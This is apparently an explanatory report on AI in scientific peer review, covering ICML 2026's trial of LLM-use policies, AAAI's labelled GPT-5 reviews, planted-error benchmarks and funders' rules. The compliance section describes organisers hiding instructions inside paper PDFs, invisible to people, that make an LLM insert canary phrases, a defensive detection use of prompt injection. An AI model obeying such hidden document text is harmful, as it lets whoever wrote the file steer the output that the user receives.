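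Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5% to 7% (30 to 40 words) longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the paper comparison but not in the reviewer comparison. The two results are compatible, because the wide interval in the reviewer comparison includes 0.08. But the small advantage may not mean that the reviews were more useful. It halved once Kim and colleagues allowed for length, and they cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had padded with useless text. The different mix of reviewers could also explain part of the advantage. The ratings may also be biased in the other direction, because ICML instructed area chairs on the rating form to give the lowest grade to a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated".

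### How many reviewers obeyed

The trial compared two rules, and its results depend on how closely reviewers followed them. Every reviewer had to confirm on the review form that they had followed their policy. There are three estimates of how many actually complied.

Kim and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers. It classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written (interval 43.8% to 52.6%), compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy (31.2% to 39.6%). It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed. So the ban changed behaviour, but about half of the reviews written under it still showed signs of AI. The human-written share was higher among reviewers who had actively chosen the ban, but still only 59.0%.

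The figure was lower in the anonymous July survey, where 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 155 of 425 (36.5%) admitted at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. The most common of these were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). A further 40.7% had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbade. Kim and colleagues don't count this as a violation. Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about the rules.

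The organisers' own check gives the lowest figure. They hid an instruction in each PDF, readable by an LLM but invisible to a person, to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000. When both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to an LLM and used its output. The organisers also read every flagged review to check for innocent explanations, such as a reviewer mentioning the hidden text after noticing it.

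The check flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. It also flagged 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, but the organisers took no action on those. The probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was about 1 in 10,000.

The three figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The check detects only reviewers who upload the PDF and copy the LLM's output into the review. Some models did not follow the hidden instruction in the organisers' tests, so 1.5% is a minimum. Pangram classifies the finished text. It can detect an LLM's wording however that wording got there, but it misses a reviewer who asked an LLM to explain a proof and then wrote the review alone. So 91.5% of permissive reviewers could report using an LLM even though Pangram classed over a third of permissive reviews as human. The survey covers uses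 that leave no trace in the text, but it relies on reviewers to report them honestly.

The survey probably underestimates how many reviewers broke the ban. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, the organisers had excluded the people they had already caught, and holders of ICML's top "Gold" reviewing award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting for the awards hardly changed the result (23.3%), but it can't correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey or lied. Pangram's figure may overstate violations, since some of the "mixed" labels could have come from grammar checkers, which were tolerated under the ban. The true share is probably between the two figures, between a quarter and a half.

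The November survey had suggested to Agarwal and colleagues that disobedience would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though they rightly advised treating that finding with great caution.

### The penalties

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that the check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted all of those reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so the organisers also deleted their remaining reviews and removed them from the pool.

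The heaviest penalty was the rejection of papers. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who review in return for having their own papers reviewed. The organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers connected with these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, without judging the papers' merits. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned of this, and the reviewers had agreed to the ban, but their co-authors may have done nothing wrong. A paper written with a lot of legitimate AI help could also be rejected because one of its authors had used AI to review someone else's paper.

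This kind of penalty works only where producers and evaluators are the same people. Each paper submitted to ICML 2026 had to supply one reviewer, and anyone submitting four or more papers also had to help run the review process (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). A journal has much less power over a volunteer reviewer who has no paper under consideration there.

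Enforcement also disrupted the review process. Area chairs had to replace deleted reviews, some of the rejected papers had already received full sets of reviews, and the organisers expected some of the punished authors to stop responding as reviewers. The organisers stressed that the offence was breaking an agreement, and that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions.

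### The risk of false accusations

If the check missed most violations, ICML could have caught more by running a detector on every review and punishing whoever it flagged, but Saha and colleagues show why this is risky. They tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews, made up of old human reviews and versions that LLMs had generated, expanded, polished or disguised.

Under a total ban, a detector could wrongly flag a review written without any AI. GPTZero flagged 1% of such reviews, which would mean about 530 false accusations across 53,000 reviews. Pangram flagged none, and its makers put its false-positive rate at about 1 in 10,000, or roughly five reviews at ICML. Labelling a polished review "AI" isn't a false accusation, because the ban covers polishing. Missed violations are a greater problem. Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reviews as human, so its count of human-written reviews at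 ICML probably includes some that an LLM had polished.

Pangram is much riskier to use under the permissive policy, which allows polishing. If about two thirds of the reviews under that policy at ICML were polished, as the survey roughly implies, Pangram's 3.1% error rate on polished reviews would produce around 700 false accusations. The organisers' check had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one false accusation among the reviews it was used to punish.

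The risk also depends on which LLM the reviewer uses. Pangram mislabelled 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, a smaller open model. Two reviewers could therefore follow the same rule equally carefully and face very different chances of being accused. Agarwal and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, noting that once a conference allows polishing, it can no longer use certain detectors to find violations.

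Detectors may be safer to use on long texts. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers ran Pangram on separate passages of each submission, then turned away 178 papers (18.4%) without review because their authors had relied heavily on AI. Saha and colleagues don't think their results undermine those decisions. A review usually fits into one passage, so a single error is enough for it to be wrongly flagged, whereas a polished paper would be wrongly rejected only if the detector made errors on a large share of its passages. But they add that an author's unusual style might trigger the same error in many passages.

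The reviewers and area chairs who answered ICML's survey drew opposite conclusions from weak enforcement. Some thought a total ban was the only defensible rule, because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors" and that conferences should judge the quality of a review, however the reviewer produced it. The evidence on false accusations partly supports both views. A total ban is easier to enforce fairly than a rule that allows polishing, but even ICML's ban, with a well-designed check and severe penalties, left most violations unpunished.

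### The effect of the policy and the effect of AI use

The near-zero difference in scores could mean that using AI doesn't change the scores reviewers give, or that the ban changed too few reviewers' behaviour for an effect to show up. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper by Kim and colleagues, helps to distinguish these explanations.

In the reviewer comparison, the permissive policy raised scores by 0.002 points, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071. It also lowered the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written from 48.2% to 35.4%, a change of 12.8 percentage points. So the policy changed the apparent authorship of only about 13 reviews in 100. If the policy affects scores only by changing AI use, those 13 reviews must account for the whole difference in the average:

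effect of AI use = effect of the policy ÷ change in AI use

This gives 0.002 ÷ 0.128, or about 0.02 points, with an interval from roughly −0.5 to +0.55. The reviewer comparison is therefore consistent with AI use raising or lowering a reviewer's score by about half a point. That could easily decide a borderline paper, since 3 is a weak reject and 4 a weak accept on ICML's scale.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

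- The policy changed scores only through AI use. This would fail if, for example, reviewers resented the ban and became harsher.
- The ban didn't lead anyone to use AI who otherwise wouldn't have.
- Pangram's labels are a fair measure of AI use.
- The 12.8-point change is exact. Its own interval runs from about 7 to 19 points, and at the lower end the range for AI use would be about one point either way.

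The answer also applies only to reviewers whose behaviour depended on the rule, not to those who would use an LLM, or refuse to, under any policy.

The survey suggests a much larger change in AI use, with 91.5% of permissive reviewers and 22.5% of conservative ones reporting that they used an LLM, a gap of 69 points. Dividing by 0.69 instead narrows the interval to about −0.10 to +0.10, which would make even a modest effect on scores unlikely. But many respondents had chosen their policy, so the survey groups weren't randomised, and some reviewers under the ban probably hid their use. If half of the conservative respondents had really used an LLM, the gap would be about 41 points and the interval about −0.16 to +0.17.

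The better figure depends on what counts as use. Pangram's is better for testing whether letting an LLM shape the text changes the score, while the survey's is better for the broader question of whether having an LLM available at all changes the score, including for reviewers who only asked about a concept they didn't know.

The paper comparison gives another estimate. Pangram classed 58.8% of the reviews of switched papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for permissive papers. Dividing the score result by this 21.8-percentage-point gap gives an interval of about −0.11 to +0.23. This estimate is less trustworthy in one way, because the two groups of papers had a different mix of reviewers, but together with the survey it makes the half-point extremes look unlikely.

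### What the trial did not test

The trial shows that the ban, at the level of compliance it got, barely changed scores or decisions. This is evidence that letting reviewers use an LLM for explanation and polishing neither distorts verdicts, at least on average, nor makes reviews much better. Of the LLM users in the survey, 76.2% said that using one had improved their reviews and 57.2% that it had made them more confident in their evaluations. But the randomised groups reported the same confidence, and area chairs saw little or no difference in quality between their reviews.

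The trial could not show whether AI helps reviewers catch more errors. Even the permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask an LLM for weaknesses, so neither group was allowed the use most likely to reveal errors. No one measured whether the reviews were correct, either. For example, AI help might lead reviewers to lower the scores of ten flawed papers by a point each and raise those of ten sound papers by the same amount. The conference would then make much better decisions, but the average score and the number of acceptances might not change.

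The average could also have stayed the same because some reviewers got better and others got worse. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a Gold-rated reviewer who worked under the permissive policy describes using an LLM to check whether papers compared themselves fairly with earlier methods, and catching several problems they would otherwise have missed. As an author, the same person received a hostile review that listed more than twenty weaknesses, several of them factually wrong, and suspected that an LLM had helped write it. The post concludes that LLMs amplify whatever a reviewer is already doing. This is one person's experience, and the author admits to having no proof that an LLM was involved in the hostile review, but the trial's averages can't rule out the post's conclusion.

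The trial also didn't measure how long reviewers spent on their reviews. In the survey, 76.3% of the reviewers who used LLMs said that it had saved them time. If they are right, the ban made reviewers work longer for the same scores and decisions, which is a drawback for a conference short of reviewers. However, Kim and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The trial also couldn't show what would happen if a conference imposed a ban on everyone, because it randomised only reviewers who would accept either policy and left out the third of reviewers who wanted to use LLMs. In the November surveys, about 40% of respondents said that a ban on LLM help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. If a ban drove reviewers away, it could do harm that this trial would not detect.

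There is good reason to suspect that AI could help reviewers find errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that the researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. They also cite a randomised study at ICLR 2025, in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. Of the reviewers who got comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and blinded evaluators found them more informative. PAT's results also suggest that AI could help, and *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure tried. But none of this shows how many more errors a human reviewer would catch with an AI assistant.

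NeurIPS designed a more direct experiment for its 2026 conference. According to its description of the study, volunteer reviewers work on each paper either without AI, with free use of an LLM built into the reviewing site, or with the same LLM and more structured guidance. The site logs every exchange with the LLM, so the researchers won't have to infer AI use from the text of a review or rely on reviewers to admit it. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing whether or how the reviewer used AI, which should show whether experts think AI-assisted reviews are better. To learn whether those reviews catch more errors, the researchers would also need papers whose errors they already know.

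## An official AI review of every paper at AAAI 2026

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, generated AI reviews itself, labeled them as such and left the decisions to people. Of the 63 AI conferences that Fichtl and colleagues surveyed, it was the only one to do so. By contrast, when reviewers use an LLM privately, they choose the model and the prompt themselves, and an editor can't tell which points came from the model.

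AAAI was short of reviewers. Its submissions rose in a year from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, and it recruited over 28,000 committee members to handle them, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Early-career researchers do much of this work unpaid, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, thinks the temptation for them to automate it is real. An official AI review doesn't remove that temptation, but the same AI reviews every paper, and everyone can see what it contributed.

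### How the system worked

The organisers ran the system on all 22,977 papers that reached full review. It used GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model, in several steps:

1. Software converted each PDF into text that preserved the equations and tables, because the model had misread them in early tests. The model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper five times, each time for a different kind of weakness. It looked at the story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), the presentation, the evaluations (datasets, comparisons and statistics), the correctness of proofs and algorithms, and the significance of the work compared with earlier research. It could run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to judge significance.
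3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
4. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, then wrote the final version.
5. A second model looked for problems such as biased or offensive language, and the organisers read every review that it flagged.

The system generated all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 a paper, or less than $23,000 in total, a cost OpenAI covered by donating computing credits. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations from 100 randomly chosen reviews and found no invented works, although one citation gave the wrong venue.

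AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* says that the AI could not score a paper, recommend a decision or replace a human reviewer. Each paper had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the AI's review appeared beside them, clearly labelled. Authors could reply to it as they would to a person. The system never answered, but the human reviewers could read the reply. Authors could not run a draft through the system before submitting, which makes AAAI's arrangement nearly the opposite of ICML's, where only authors got the official AI feedback.

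The conference also used AI closer to the decision on each paper. In the second phase, the senior committee members who oversee the reviewers got an AI summary of the reviews and discussion. The summary made no recommendation either, but a busy member who relies on it lets the AI choose which arguments get attention.

### What authors and reviewers thought

AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48).

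The AI did worse on the other three. Respondents thought it more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members saw them more as different from human reviews than as better. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

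These results are encouraging but have several weaknesses. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI. Only the human reviews included scores, so an author angry about a low score could blame only the human reviewers. The headline averages also compare different groups of people. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews, whereas authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly, perhaps because many have just had papers rejected, this alone would make the AI look better. Biswas and colleagues also compared responses within each group and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

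### Being preferred and being correct

The AAAI survey shows which reviews people liked, but they may have liked reviews that were wrong. Respondents said the AI found more technical errors than human reviewers did, but also made more technical errors itself. Authors would therefore get more valid criticisms and more false ones from an AI review, and would have to work out which were which.

Hiding who wrote the reviews removes some of the bias, but a fluent, specific and mistaken criticism can still look useful to anyone who doesn't check it against the paper. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in King and Worthington's study, both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews to the experts' in the large majority of cases. Former editors are good judges of what a useful review looks like, but they too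 would need to check the paper to catch such a mistake.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. King and Worthington cite two recent comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

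A more demanding method is to judge each criticism separately. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed every point that human and AI reviewers had raised about papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers then built an automatic benchmark from the scientists' criteria. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 41% and 51% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing good points and making bad ones. Newer models may do better, but these scores are much less favourable to AI reviewers than the preference results.

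Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI reviews may already do the reviewer's job of helping authors improve a paper, but that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. This distinction is sensible because an author can check a false criticism and ignore it, but an editor who believes it may reject the paper.

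### The benchmark of planted weaknesses

Biswas and colleagues also tested the AAAI system on 783 weaknesses that they used an LLM to insert into papers accepted at the previous year's conference. Each test paper contained one inserted weakness.

Suppose, for example, that a paper compares its method with the three best existing ones. The LLM deletes the strongest of the three from the paper's source file but leaves in the claim that the new method beats all previous work. The researchers check that the edited file still produces a readable paper, and the system reviews it. Another model then judges whether the review identified the planted weakness. To pass, the review has to mention the missing method, and a general complaint about thin experiments isn't enough.

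For comparison, the researchers had the same papers reviewed with a single prompt. The table gives the share of planted weaknesses found.

| Type of weakness | Number planted | Single prompt | Step devoted to this type | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
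| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found 500 of the 783 weaknesses, while the single prompt found 336. A reviewer who privately asks a chatbot to review a paper is doing something close to the single prompt, so a carefully built official system has an advantage over private use.

The significance row shows that the dedicated step found 82 of the 154 weaknesses in significance, but the final review mentioned only 69. The system therefore left out at least 13 weaknesses it had already found. This fits the survey complaint that the AI didn't identify which issues mattered most.

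The benchmark measures how many planted weaknesses the system found but not how many false alarms it raised, so a system that criticized everything would score well. The benchmark also uses LLMs to plant the weaknesses and judge the reviews, and an LLM may be unusually good at spotting the kinds of flaws that another LLM introduces.

### Do people or models find more errors?

The test in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw is now old, and AI results from that period were also modest. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 found the inserted errors in 7 of 13 short papers. Neither result is much evidence about current models, and one flaw is a poor basis for judging human reviewers in general.

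*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026), the newest benchmark, tested twelve AI systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. On clean copies, most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked, such as the full text of a cited paper.

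*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports worse results in medicine and general science. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and found that four current models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The models also recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Some of these recommendations may have been fair, since top journals do publish flawed papers. But an editor can't use a model's recommendations to tell better papers from worse ones if it recommends major revision for all of them.

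Both studies tested only AI. Fichtl and colleagues compared AI with human reviewers directly, though they used concerns raised by human reviewers rather than known errors. On papers from *Nature Communications*, GPT-5 raised 33% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found between them, while a single human raised 14% of those found by the others. The AI reviews were more than twice as long, which explains part of the lead. But their long lists aren't simply nitpicking, since GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones across both sets of papers in the study.

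Human reviewers also miss things that software finds easily. GPTZero found apparently invented references in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had passed. The organisers of CHI 2027 cite these cases in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and conclude that "humans and automated systems fail in different ways".

The evidence probably means that a good AI system finds many errors that a typical reviewer would miss, a weak one finds few, and neither finds all of them. To learn whether experts or current models find more, researchers would have to test both on papers with the same planted errors, preferably new papers, because models may have memorized old ones. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected, it named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time.

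### AI feedback on reviewers' own reviews at ICLR 2025

An official AI can also help reviewers without reviewing the paper itself. The ICLR 2025 trial mentioned in the previous section tested such a system (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It could not suggest new points or change the reviews.

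The researchers randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to get feedback and 22,364 to get none. The system compared each review in the first group with the paper about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed errors and nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked comments that were unhelpful or merely repeated the reviewer's words. Feedback went to 18,946 reviews and cost about 50 cents for each. Most of the other reviews in that group needed none.

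One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Even this light form of help can put AI-written text into a human's review.

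Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so the feedback probably caused a little under two thirds of the revisions in the feedback group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure reflects the feedback's effect at its best. Across everyone assigned to get feedback, the average review grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

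The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. Of the papers with at least one review assigned to get feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. As in the ICML trial, nobody measured whether the criticisms were right. The system commented on misunderstandings only when it could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong, so these comments were rare. The feedback made reviews clearer, but there is little evidence that it made them more accurate.

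### CHI's narrower tools

CHI, which received 6,730 complete submissions in 2026, is more cautious than AAAI. For 2027 it will pilot one tool that checks whether submissions are complete, one that helps match papers to reviewers, and one that supports desk-rejection decisions. The organisers also describe a fourth tool, which would assess papers against a set of criteria to assist desk rejection, but CHI won't use it in peer review in 2027.

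None of the three tools in use writes a review, and no AI may accept or reject a paper. Cox and colleagues admit that promising a "human in the loop" isn't enough. People provide a safeguard only if they know what the tool produces, what to do with it and what happens when they disagree with it. The organisers also worry that AI could disadvantage qualitative or unconventionally structured research. They plan to report on the pilot afterwards.

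CHI's desk rejection tool needs the most scrutiny because its mistakes can do more harm than those in AAAI's AI reviews, even though it does less of the reviewing. A mistaken criticism in an AAAI review appears beside human reviews, and authors can answer it. But a paper that CHI wrongly rejects at the first stage never gets a full review, even if a human made the final decision.

### Scores that change when the same paper is assessed again

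Critics object that an AI may give the same paper a different score each time. *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (Yang et al., October 2026), a University of Auckland study, had models review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers, and calls this a failure at "the most basic task".

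That is too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a very strict test. A model that gave every paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass it for only about 57% of papers:

0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

The real rate of agreement could be lower than 94.5% if some papers are much harder to score than others. Still, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

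Human decisions vary too. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%), according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Among ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, Guo found that one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. A model can be more consistent than this without being accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake.

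Guo found a much bigger problem when the model itself changes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave an accepting score to 62% of 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 10%. The gap was similar for two Gemini models, which gave accepting scores to 68% and 15% of 60 papers. Rerunning the same version on about two dozen papers changed only one to five verdicts. Telling both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap between them.

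The models agreed far better on which papers were stronger. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although one version accepted far more papers than the other. The newer version may rank papers better than a human reviewer does. On 99 papers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance. A conference could therefore use a model's ranking with some confidence, but would have to reset any cut-off for each new version.

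AAAI avoided most of this problem by forbidding scores and promising not to change the system during the process. But the criticisms also vary between versions. Guo removed the scores and verdicts from the Opus reviews and had models rate papers from the criticisms alone. The newer version's criticisms lowered the share of accepting scores by 35 percentage points. The newer version also listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. A human who reads 27 weaknesses may well think less of a paper than one who reads 12, even without a score.

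Judging a paper's overall quality is harder to automate than finding its flaws. For example, four leading models reviewed a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026. All four noticed the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section, but two gave the paper 4 out of 4, one gave it 3 and one gave it 2.

### Anchoring on the AI's view

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first opinion one hears. A reviewer who reads the AI's criticisms before forming a view may look mainly for evidence that supports them. Human reviewers already influence each other in this way. *The Review Lottery* cites a study of a large conference on language processing, in which reviewers' final scores depended largely on their initial scores and on how far those were from other reviewers' scores.

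At AAAI, 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. This is weak evidence against anchoring, since people often don't notice what has influenced them. A change also isn't always bad, since a reviewer who accepts a paper with a broken proof should change their mind when the AI finds the error. Changes do harm when the AI is wrong and the reviewer doesn't check.

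AAAI can't tell how often either happened, because it gave every paper an AI review and had no control group. The pilot's biggest missed opportunity was not withholding the AI review from a random tenth of papers, which would have taken almost no extra effort and let AAAI compare human scores and decisions with and without it.

The simplest protection is to have reviewers submit their own assessment before they see the AI's. The ICLR 2025 system used this order, and on average the feedback group's scores changed no more than the control group's. That is reassuring, but the ICLR system commented on the review and offered no opinion of the paper, so it gave reviewers less to anchor on. Reviewers who have already settled on a verdict when they see the AI review may also be reluctant to admit a mistake.

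### Reviews growing alike

There is now good evidence that reviews of the same paper are becoming more similar. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an LLM to list the separate criticisms in about 300,000 ICLR reviews and to match those that raised the same problem. For two reviews of the same paper:

overlap = problems raised by both ÷ problems raised by the review with fewer

If one review raises six problems, another raises ten and they share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews didn't get shorter, but a third review added an average of 5.46 new problems to those raised by the other two, down from 6.12.

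LLMs are probably part of the cause. In the 2026 and 2027 data, pairs of reviews flagged by an AI-text detector overlapped by 4.5 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper, though Gusev cautions that this comparison doesn't prove that LLMs caused the difference. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used an LLM in ways a detector can't catch, or something else may have changed.

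These figures describe reviewers' own use of AI, and they arguably support having an official AI review. AAAI labelled its AI review, so the people making the decision could count the AI's assessment once instead of mistaking it for agreement among independent experts. This works only if reviewers don't also consult an LLM or copy from the official review.

A single official system does create a similar risk across the whole conference. If it tends to miss a certain kind of flaw or undervalue a certain kind of research, it will do so for all 22,977 papers, whereas the blind spots of thousands of human reviewers partly cancel out. Authors may also learn what it rewards and try to influence its reviews. AAAI's human reviewers offered some protection against both problems because the AI review was added to theirs. A conference that replaced some human reviews with an AI review would lose much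 of that protection.

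## Grant agencies and conferences with more submissions than reviewers can read

AAAI responded to a shortage of reviewers by adding an AI review to every paper. Research funders face a similar shortage, but most forbid reviewers from using AI to judge applications. They save time in other ways, such as discussing fewer applications or asking fewer people to review each one.

### What funders allow

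NIH restricted its reviewers first. In June 2023, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) barred them from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, in order to protect confidentiality. Reviewers must certify before each meeting that they will comply. NIH may make exceptions for technology that reviewers need for accessibility.

The rule for applicants followed two years later and took effect on September 25, 2025. NIH (2025) explained that investigators had used AI tools to submit more than 40 distinct applications in one round. It now refuses any application that AI substantially developed, in whole or in part, and accepts no more than six a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Training and conference grants are exempt from the cap. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may open a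 misconduct inquiry, withhold future awards or end the grant.

The cap is much easier to enforce than the AI rule because NIH only has to count applications. For the AI rule, NIH has to decide what "substantially developed" means and then detect it, and detectors are least reliable on text that a person and an LLM wrote together.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, gives applicants more freedom. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages them to disclose how they used generative AI and holds them responsible for the result. Reviewers may use AI with public information, but they may not upload any part of a proposal to an AI tool that NSF hasn't approved. This rule is mainly about where the proposal goes, so NSF could relax it by approving a secure tool. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research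 Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, NSF extended its definition of research misconduct in December 2025 to cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI, including by reviewers.

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of frontier research, requires reviewers to protect confidentiality and forbids them to delegate any of the evaluation (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). They therefore can't have an AI model summarise a proposal to save reading time, or judge its methods or novelty, even if the model runs on their own computer. They may use AI to polish their language, search for background information and, with a secure tool, expand their own bullet points into paragraphs, though the ERC would prefer the bullet points.

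In its position statement, last updated in March 2026, the ERC accepts that researchers use AI to brainstorm, search the literature and revise text, and holds applicants fully responsible for their proposals (ERC, 2023). In March 2024, its policy was still not to police AI use by either applicants or reviewers, according to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*.

The ERC's rule is more coherent than one based only on confidentiality, because its reasoning still applies when the AI tool is private. But the ERC also bars reviewers from asking AI whether a finished review has missed anything important, on the grounds that deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgement. This goes too far, since a reviewer who has already read the proposal and written an assessment delegates very little by asking a private model what the review missed and then deciding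 whether the model is right.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, lets applicants use AI to develop hypotheses or generate an abstract. Under its policy *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, applicants should declare substantive uses like these but needn't declare translation or language editing. They may not generate whole sections without human involvement or use AI in interviews. Assessors may use AI only to refine their language, and they may not enter the application into the tool.

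UKRI also tells assessors not to consider, or even speculate about, whether an applicant used AI. Li found no such protection in the reviewer guidelines of ten publishers and conferences. UKRI's rule makes it safer for applicants to be honest about using AI, but it also stops assessors from raising a reasonable suspicion that applicants don't understand their own proposal.

| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers |
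|---|---|---|
| NIH | Limited help only, and six applications a year | No generative AI for analysis or critiques |
| NSF | May use AI; NSF encourages disclosure | No proposal content in unapproved AI tools |
| UKRI | May use AI with human involvement; should declare substantive use | Language refinement only |
| ERC | May use AI but take full responsibility | Language help and background searches; no AI summaries or assessments |

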